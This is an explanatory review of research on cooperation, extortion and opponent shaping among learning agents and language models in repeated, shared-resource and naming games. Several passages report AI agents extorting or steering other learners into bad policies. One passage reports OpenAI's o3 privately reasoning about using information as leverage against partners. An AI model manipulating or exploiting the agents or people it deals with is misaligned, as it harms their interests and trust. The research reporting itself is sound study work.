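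In a mixed population, playing against independent learners pushes an agent from defection towards extortion, and playing against other learning-aware agents pushes it from extortion towards cooperation. Over 32 runs, Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed groups cooperated robustly, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. In the mixed groups, mutual defection was no longer a Nash equilibrium. Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either, because an agent can shape independent learners faster by departing from it slightly. Agents that did so still cooperated fully with each other.

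LOLA leads to cooperation for the same reason. A LOLA agent simulates its opponent as an independent learner, starting from the opponent's current policy. After one or two simulated steps, the simulated opponent still plays much like the real LOLA opponent, so both pressures are present. After many steps, the two play differently, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by varying the number of simulated steps. Few steps led to cooperation, and many led to low rewards for both agents. A fresh independent learner trained against one of the policies from the 20-step runs gave in to unfair cooperation, so the agents in those runs had been trying to extort each other rather than simply giving up on cooperation.

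Exact calculation is possible only in very small games, so Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural networks that take a long record of past episodes as input. An independent learner usually averages over many games before each update, 16 in this case, so a single move hardly affects what it learns. The researchers' training rule corrects for this by crediting a move with the later rewards in all 16 games. In a population where three quarters of the encounters were with independent learners, the networks extorted the independent learners and cooperated with each other, although they were not given the opponent's type. With an older rule that gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group defected.

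When the test was repeated in a small river-cleaning game like the one in the previous section, the trained agents got independent learners to do more of the cleaning and to disable them less often. The independent learners also earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods. When learning-aware agents met each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly.

### One agent that learns at two speeds

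This account still needs a fast learner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that one agent can fill both roles. A network that reads a game's history can adapt during the game through in-context learning, while training changes its weights between games. Because it adapts during the game, other agents can extort it, and through training it can learn to extort them.

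They tested this in the same donation game, played for 100 rounds. Each learning agent was a small recurrent network, which processes the history one round at a time and keeps a running summary. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents with memory-one strategies. Each fixed opponent's five probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, so these opponents ranged from near-constant defectors to close imitations of tit-for-tat. An agent could find out who it was facing only from the moves.

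Defecting is the right choice against most of these fixed opponents. Constant defection earns a calculated average of 1 per round against them, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. Constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7% of them. The agents are therefore very unlikely to have learned a general habit of cooperation from the fixed opponents.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. One was A2C, a standard algorithm that makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected. Agents trained with A2C are independent learners in the usual sense.

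The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their own. The network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, the opponent's moves and the rewards. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds to estimate Q, the total reward each option would bring. It then chooses according to

π(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

Here p(a) is the network's prediction of its own move, and β sets how strongly the estimated reward shifts that prediction. With β = 0.01, an advantage of 10 points raises a move's odds by about a tenth. Weis and colleagues then trained the network on the games it had played this way, so that it learned to predict its improved play, and repeated the cycle 30 times. Before the first cycle, the network had learned to predict 200,000 games between random memory-one players.

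On average over ten runs, agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. Neither method included a formula for how the opponent learns or fixed any agent as the fast or slow learner.

### Taking the mechanism apart

Weis and colleagues ran two ablations, which are repeats of an experiment with one ingredient removed. The first removed the fixed opponents, so each agent trained only against another learning agent. In the second, each agent received a description of its opponent at the start of the game, which either gave a fixed opponent's exact probabilities or identified the opponent as a learning agent. In both ablations, agents trained by either method ended up defecting against each other.

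Agents trained without fixed opponents defected, as we would expect if cooperation depends on adapting within the game, because an agent that always meets the same kind of partner gains little from learning to adapt. For PPI, this ablation also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so it changed two things at once. But the A2C agents had no such initial training and also defected.

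The result with descriptions is more surprising because the extra information left both sides worse off. The likely reason is that an agent given a description of its opponent no longer has to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves. It can use the description to adapt to fixed opponents and play a separate, rigid policy against other learners, which they cannot extort. Son and colleagues' agents that saw only the last move also cooperated less when they could identify their opponents, but for a different reason.

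To check each link in the argument, Weis and colleagues then trained PPI agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed opponents, and it found the best response to whichever strategy it faced within a single game. Next they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, and the new one learned to exploit this by steering it into unfair cooperation.

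Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Cooperation increased within each game, as each agent responded to the other's pressure. Training reinforced this change, so cooperation also increased from one game to the next. This matches what happened to the extortioners of Meulemans and colleagues, but here the fast adaptation took place in context.

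The A2C results are less clear. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round against its frozen opponent, more than the reward for mutual cooperation, while the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9. But the A2C extortioner's rewards varied irregularly over the game, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick against that particular opponent. When two A2C extortioners trained against each other, they at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C agents in the full mixed population reached cooperation, possibly because the fixed opponents kept them adapting within the game, but no experiment tests that explanation.

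In games from an early stage of mixed training, both kinds of agent tried to extort their partner in the opening rounds, and cooperation rose afterwards. When an opponent's moves showed that it was fixed and did not reciprocate, the agents mostly defected.

### How far the result reaches

All of this evidence comes from one two-player game with two moves. For reasons covered in earlier sections, cooperation is probably harder to sustain in larger groups, where an agent can't aim its retaliation at one defector and meets each partner less often. The game also always lasts 100 rounds, and a known last round gives players a reason to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game for their small networks, but a more capable network might learn to count the rounds.

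The researchers also chose the pool of fixed opponents by hand. They used uniformly random memory-one strategies, which are convenient, but nobody knows how much variety the mechanism needs, or whether it would still work if most of the pool were, for example, constant defectors. Conclusions about this game often change with the opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, and they warn that typical results rest on a small and somewhat arbitrary selection of opponents.

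It is also unclear whether the PPI agents' cooperation rests on correct predictions. Weis and colleagues analyse where PPI training can settle, and show that an agent whose predictions match every game that occurs may still be wrong about moves that agents no longer make. Such an agent could keep cooperating because it wrongly expects defection to go badly. Its cooperation would be stable under training without being a Nash equilibrium. The A2C agents choose their moves without simulating the future, so they do not have this problem in the same form.

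The most serious limit is that the cooperation depends on each side's ability to exploit the other. The agents have not learned to value their partner's reward, and they defect against a partner that cannot punish them. If one side is much better at shaping, or only one side keeps training, then by the same argument extortion should result. Weis and colleagues produced that outcome when they trained a new agent against a frozen one. A commercial model whose weights stay fixed after release, but which adapts within a conversation, would be in the frozen agent's position if a competitor trained against it.

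### Shaping a language model

Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to large language models, because these models already learn in context and train on very diverse data, but they did not test one. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did so in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using the older division into fast and slow learners. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, and answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. One copy updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

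In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an ordinary learner ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each. The shaper earned 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five runs. At first the shaper and its opponent both cooperated often. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and slowly reduced it further. An ordinary learner given extra information about past rounds did not achieve this result, so the shaper's success seems to come from its longer view in training. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

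This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. An extorted player does best by giving in, but this opponent could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. The shaper had led it into a bad policy that the opponent's own training had not corrected.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is the best response to a cooperator, nine in ten pairs of ordinary copies settled on the worse equilibrium, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, every run reached the better equilibrium, and both players earned 3.96. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, all runs ended in mutual cooperation. The opponent's payoffs stayed the same, so it still had a reason to defect in any single round, but it earned 2.86, up from 1.00 without a shaper. The players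 in these games could influence each other only through their moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that models able to announce their intentions or negotiate before a move might shape each other quite differently.

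## Language models in repeated games and shared-resource games

The shaper and its opponent changed their weights between episodes, but in most experiments with language models the weights stay fixed. Before each move, the researchers send the model a prompt, a text containing the rules of the game, a record of earlier rounds and a request for a choice. The model replies with a letter or a number, and a program calculates the payoffs and adds the round to the record. Every prompt has to include the record because the model retains nothing between requests.

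The models' weights are fixed during these games, so any learning has to happen in context. A model that cooperates in every round may be responding to a cooperative partner, or it may cooperate whatever happens. To tell which, researchers have to change the game or the other players and see whether the model's choices change. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports such a test with the prisoner's dilemma, in which models responded within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy.

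### Two-player games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports early experiments in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. GPT-4 also failed to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

Newer models are more varied. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. This gave them the model's whole memory-one strategy, including its responses to situations that rarely arise in play. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

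All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. GPT-4o defected after any other outcome, a strategy called grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after it had cooperated and the other player had not. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to win-stay, lose-shift, but cooperated after mutual defection only 21 times in 50. GPT-5 fell between Claude's strategy and win-stay, lose-shift. Llama 3.3 70B was the most forgiving, and cooperated 13 times in 50 with a player who had just exploited it.

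In an endless game, each of these strategies is a best response to itself. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, this remains true only of GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies. Claude's strategy, for example, is no longer a best response to itself. A player who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so any chance of an early end makes defection slightly better.

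Pal and colleagues then raised the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50%, which should make cooperation less attractive. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less, while Claude and Llama did not change their strategies. When the five models played each other and copies of themselves for a known ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated throughout, even though defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does. GPT-5 defected only in that round.

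*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in ten games, most of them prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten. The larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller ones also played against each other.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Opponents |
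|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
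| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | Fixed strategies only |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | Fixed strategies only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | Fixed strategies only |

Among the smaller models, cooperation fell across OpenAI generations and rose across Google generations. Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because their opponents differed and each large model played each opponent only once per game. The difference in opponents matters most for models that reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so its average depends heavily on how often its opponents defect. GPT-5 Nano's low rate depends less on its opponents, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after they had cooperated.

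Models with similar average cooperation rates can also use different strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth and last round, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth.

### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write its whole strategy before the game starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

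Each model wrote 25 strategies of each of the three kinds in plain language and converted them into programs, which played one another for 1,000 rounds. Each run of a simulation then started with twelve agents, four of each kind. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to replace others with copies of themselves, and the run ended when only one kind remained. If all three kinds were equally successful, each would be the last one left in a third of the runs.

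Aggressive agents won far fewer runs. With the plain prompt, they had won 14% of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They won 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They lost because the cooperative strategies retaliated. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned about 1.9 a round against its cooperative ones, which earned almost 3 against each other.

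Errors weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressive agents won 14% to 31% of runs with the plain prompt. When eight of the twelve agents also started out aggressive, they won 52% to 77% of runs across all the prompts Zúñiga Bolívar tried.

Over the whole experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive populations and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. In Affonso's results, however, Gemini 3 Flash cooperates far more than GPT-5 Mini, so the behavior of a company's existing models does not reliably predict how its next model will play.

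### Shared resources and the effect of reasoning

In a commons game, each agent gains by taking more of a resource that can run out. Suppose the fish left in a lake at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely, but if they take much more, the stock shrinks and may collapse. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put groups of five copies of one model into simulations of this kind. Even the best model of the time kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs, and agents that couldn't talk to each other overused it by 22%.

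Adding one sentence to the prompt kept the resource going four months longer on average. The sentence told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains. Piatti and colleagues describe this as asking agents to imagine that everybody acts as they do. But the sentence also tells agents the sustainable amount, so the improvement may come partly from their not having to calculate it.

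In a public-goods game, agents contribute to a shared benefit instead of drawing on a shared stock. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so if all seven agents were in one group, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

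| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show the reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. All of them contributed less than the other models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3.

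The table does not show that reasoning itself reduces cooperation, because all five reasoning entries come from one company and differ from the other models in more than reasoning. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. Affonso's results allow a closer comparison because they include two models with reasoning on and off. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at 39.3% and 39.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 28.5% without reasoning and 26.5% with it. A company's training therefore seems a more likely explanation than reasoning for the differences in cooperation.

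Some capable models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 often wrote in its private notes about using information as leverage. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly in that task, but because it lacked the skill. A poor group result therefore doesn't always mean the agents chose not to cooperate.

### Whether models respond to the stakes

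Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five current models in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability p. When each player contributes 20 units, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20. When nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing if p is below one half and 20 units each if p is above one half.

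At every risk level above zero, players running on Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed close to 20 each. Grok 4.20 players contributed far more and often continued after their group had reached the target. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

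All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about as much as usual even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Strong risk aversion can't explain this, though it could explain why a model contributes at low risk. When Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models which choice earned more at a given risk, three of the five mostly answered correctly, yet their contributions in the game hardly changed.

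The models responded to the other players. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners that always contributed 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained at least 69% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the outcome was certain, but no model kept all its money in the games where that was best. The models therefore learned about their partners in context, but in most of them this learning adjusted a habit of contributing an equal share and did not replace it with a best response.

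### What a longer memory does

The record in the prompt is the model's only memory of the game, so researchers can shorten it and see what changes. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated two-dimensional space, where they could move and play the prisoner's dilemma with nearby copies. Each agent's prompt included its neighbours' current moves and up to three of its past encounters with each neighbour. In one version, the prompt also included random scores for personality traits such as agreeableness.

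| Past encounters shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Without memory, the agents gathered into large cooperative clusters. When agents with personalities remembered one encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, they scattered and defected. Hishiki and colleagues argue that disagreeable or anxious agents defect first, and that remembering those defections keeps the others from forgiving them. Memory reduced cooperation much less when agents had no personalities, so it was most harmful when some agents already tended to defect.

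The agents' written reasons also became more negative about the past as memory got longer, even in the first 30 of the 500 steps. Hishiki and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, but the agents started as a mixture of cooperators and defectors, so a longer record would also have contained more defections from the beginning.

The effect may differ between models. An earlier version of the study reported the opposite for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that cooperated more with a longer memory, but the revised version omits those results pending further validation. Other experiments suggest that a long record doesn't always prevent cooperation. Every model in Affonso's comparison saw all the earlier rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the least cooperative models in that comparison, which fits its behaviour on the plane.

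A longer history of play can make a cooperative model less forgiving. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to Claude Sonnet 4 instead of only the last one, it defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.

### Whether models recognise the game

The prisoner's dilemma appears in so many books and papers that a model may repeat what it has read about the game instead of working out what to do. Researchers often try to prevent this by removing the game's name and calling the moves L and R, as Pal and colleagues did. But their first experiment kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are so common that a model may still recognize the game.

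The test with two remembered rounds is a better control, because much less has been written about such strategies. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy and are best responses to themselves in an endless game, but Gemini and Llama did not. At least three of the models therefore did more than repeat the best-known strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar also disguised the game as a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and translated the resulting strategies back into the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often aggressive agents won in games without errors.

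| Model | Equal start, plain | Equal start, disguised | Aggressive majority, plain | Aggressive majority, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |

Cooperative agents still won most often from an equal start, but aggressive agents did better in every case when the game was disguised. This may be partly because models write crude aggressive strategies for familiar games. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost always defected and earned about 1.1 a round against cooperative ones. The aggressive strategies it wrote for the disguised game earned about 2.4. Each result comes from a single set of 75 strategies, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

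Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini behaved much the same when a story replaced the usual description of the public-goods game. Affonso planned similar checks but did not run them at scale, so it is still unclear how much recognizing the game affected the results of the widest comparison of recent models.

### How much the wording matters

When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always, while Llama played grim trigger and GPT-5 played a version of win-stay, lose-shift. Game theory assumes players already have this goal, so part of the cooperation under neutral prompts may come from models pursuing a different goal when the prompt gives none.

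Huynh and colleagues separated the effect of stating a goal from the effect of moral language. In their usual prompt, they called the pool a climate account and told players that the group "must" reach its target. They removed such phrases in a neutral version, and in a third version they also told players that only their own final payment mattered. The table gives the average contribution out of 40.

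| Model | No risk, usual prompt | No risk, neutral | No risk, own payment | 10% risk, own payment | 90% risk, own payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

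Removing the moral language made little difference. Stating the goal stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing when there was no risk, but even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Cooperation rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, though some behaviors change less than others when the prompt changes.

### Copies of one model

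When every player runs on the same model, high cooperation may only reflect a habit that all the copies share. Playing against a copy also changes the incentives. If two players are certain to make the same move, cooperating earns each of them 3 and defecting earns 1, so even a selfish player should cooperate. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that seven frontier models responded to this incentive. Their cooperation depended on how likely the other player was to make the same choice, and when that likelihood was the same, they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

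Mixed groups are a more direct control. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, different models cooperated with each other as readily as with copies of themselves. But in the shared-risk game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, and when Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The Gemini agents had contributed exactly what was needed from them, so there was no surplus to cover the shortfall.

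Simulations also showed which models would spread in mixed groups if users copied whoever earned most. Within one group, the player that contributes least always earns most, so in a population of six agents Qwen spread at the expense of the others. At a risk of 90%, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that repeatedly met in random groups of six, Gemini spread instead at moderate and high risk, because Qwen agents more often met each other and missed the target.

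*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a follow-up by Willis and others, let agents copy successful strategies in three shared-resource and public-goods games. In all three, large groups ended up behaving selfishly and getting low payoffs. Copying successful strategies can also favour cooperation if the rules reward cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) gave mixed groups of models mechanisms such as contracts, and selection for better-performing agents raised cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%.

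## A population of language models settles on a name

In a pure coordination game, both players earn more when their choices match, and it doesn't matter which choice they match on. Neither can gain at the other's expense, as agents could in the games of the previous section. A convention is a solution to this kind of problem that a whole community follows, such as driving on the left. Each driver has a reason to keep left as long as the others do, even without preferring that side.

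Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions arise. In this game, randomly paired agents each propose a name and try to match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They tested whether a population would agree on one name without central coordination, and whether a single agent's behaviour would reveal which name would win.

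### The rules

Each population usually had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An encounter has five steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, ten letters in random order to use as names, and a record of its own last five encounters.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
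4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. The program adds the encounter to both agents' records and drops any that are more than five encounters old.

The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which letter Player 1 should pick. It doesn't mention that the partner changes or that other agents exist. An agent therefore has a reason to match its partner but not to aim for agreement across the population.

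### The first encounters by hand

The game is easier to follow with only two names, Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 picks each name after each short history, so we can trace a few encounters among four agents.

Agents 1 and 2 meet first. They have no memories, so each picks more or less at random. Agent 1 picks Q, agent 2 picks M, and both lose 50 points. Agents 3 and 4 then meet, both happen to pick M, and both gain 100.

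Next, agent 1 meets agent 3. Agent 1 failed with Q and saw its partner choose M, so it now picks M with probability 0.951. Agent 3 succeeded with M and repeats it with probability 0.990. They match on M about 94% of the time.

Agent 2 then meets agent 4. Agent 2 failed with M and saw its partner choose Q, so it almost certainly picks Q, while agent 4 almost certainly repeats M, and they fail to match. Agent 2 has now failed once with each name, and it returns to M in its next encounter with probability 0.848. If it meets agent 1, which has just succeeded with M, they will probably match. Agent 4 will probably try Q next, because its last partner chose Q.

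After a single encounter, Llama 3.1 repeats a successful name 99.4% of the time and switches after a failure 97.3% of the time. But if every agent always followed this pattern, the population would never agree, because two agents that failed to match would swap names and the number of agents using each name would stay the same. Agreement depends on how agents respond to longer histories.

### Agreement across the population

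In the game with ten names, one name took over by about population round 15 in every model except Llama 2, which was slower. Later papers from the same research group define a population round as having as many encounters as there are agents. If that definition applies here, each agent had played about 30 times by round 15.

Populations of Llama 3 also reached agreement with 200 agents, in about as many rounds, and when they could choose from all 26 letters. Results were similar with two reworded prompts and with names made of random characters.

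Once a population has agreed, every agent's record shows five successful encounters with the same name. The convention is then the simplest kind of shared context, in which each agent has its own copy. It isn't common ground in Lewis's sense, because nothing in an agent's record indicates that a wider population uses the name.

### Collective bias

Some letters won much more often than others, though each should win about equally often if the names were interchangeable. The favourites also differed between models. This may be partly because agents prefer certain letters from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly picked A in their first encounter, and their populations always settled on A.

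Flint Ashery and colleagues used the pair Q and M to test whether a bias could arise without such a preference. They asked agents with empty memories to choose between the two letters thousands of times, then ran 40 populations of each model.

| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
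| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first-choice percentages differs significantly from 50%, yet populations of two of the models settled on M every time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence is weaker for Claude, since a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The measurements for Llama 3.1 show where the bias comes from. Its choices still show no significant preference at the second encounter, but they do by the third. The table compares histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. Each pair of letters gives the agent's choice followed by its partner's.

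| History | Picks M next | Mirrored history | Picks Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ, then QM | 0.848 | QM, then MQ | 0.451 |
| QQ, then QM | 0.936 | MM, then MQ | 0.841 |
| QM, then MM | 1.000 | MQ, then QQ | 0.996 |
| MM, then MM | 0.999 | QQ, then QQ | 0.989 |

M has the higher probability in all four rows, whereas a model that treated the names alike would have equal probabilities in each row. If the eight histories are equally common, agents pick M 56.3% of the time at the third encounter, and the first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the 6.3 percentage points above 50%.

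In that row, an agent that has failed with M and then with Q usually goes back to M. An agent that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q less than half the time, and otherwise tries M again. When it stays with M, its partner from the last failure usually switches to M, so M gains a user instead of the two agents just swapping names. Later agents then meet M more often and succeed with it more often, which adds to its advantage.

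Training the model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause the bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random strings that it chose about equally often at first. By the second encounter, it favoured one of them 63% of the time.

### A property of the group or of each copy

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing isolated agents doesn't easily reveal the collective bias, which is true when the agents' memories are empty. But a single copy of Llama 3.1 given the history MQ, then QM, will pick M with a probability of 0.848, even with no population. Their charts show that the probability for each memory stays fixed throughout a run, so the preference is a disposition that each copy already has and that appears only after certain histories.

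A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), supports this interpretation. It used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. When there are two names and an agent remembers up to five encounters, it can have 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. The researchers recorded a model's choice probabilities for each memory, then simulated populations by drawing each agent's next choice from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched populations in which the model itself made every choice. One copy's choice probabilities and the rule for pairing agents are therefore enough to reproduce the collective bias.

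The population still matters because encounters between agents determine which histories arise and how often. In some runs with Llama 3.1, agents slightly favoured Q at the second encounter, but the population settled on M. The outcome also depends on the number of agents. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" at first, yet populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

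So a group's preference can differ from its members' first choices, but the preference isn't information that only the group holds. Every copy has all the probabilities in its weights, and an experimenter could work out the favoured name from one copy by simulating the encounters. In the first section's terms, the information is redundant across the agents.

When either name can win, the list doesn't determine which one wins a given run. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studied this with GPT-4o agents that chose between "Dog" and "Cat" and received no reward for matching. Either name could win with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

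His explanation starts from the difference between what an agent would probably choose and the single name it produces. In his model, x is the listener's probability of choosing "Dog", and y is 1 if it hears "Dog" and 0 if it hears "Cat". After each encounter,

x ← (1 − α)x + αy

where α sets how strongly one message affects the listener. Suppose both agents start at 0.5 and α is 0.2. If the speaker happens to produce "Dog", the listener moves to 0.6. The listener is now more likely to produce "Dog" itself, so an accident becomes evidence for the next agent. If the speaker could send its probability of 0.5 instead of one word, the listener would stay at 0.5 and no convention would form. In a large population, each accident affects a smaller share of the agents, so chance tends to cancel out and even a weak bias decides the winner.

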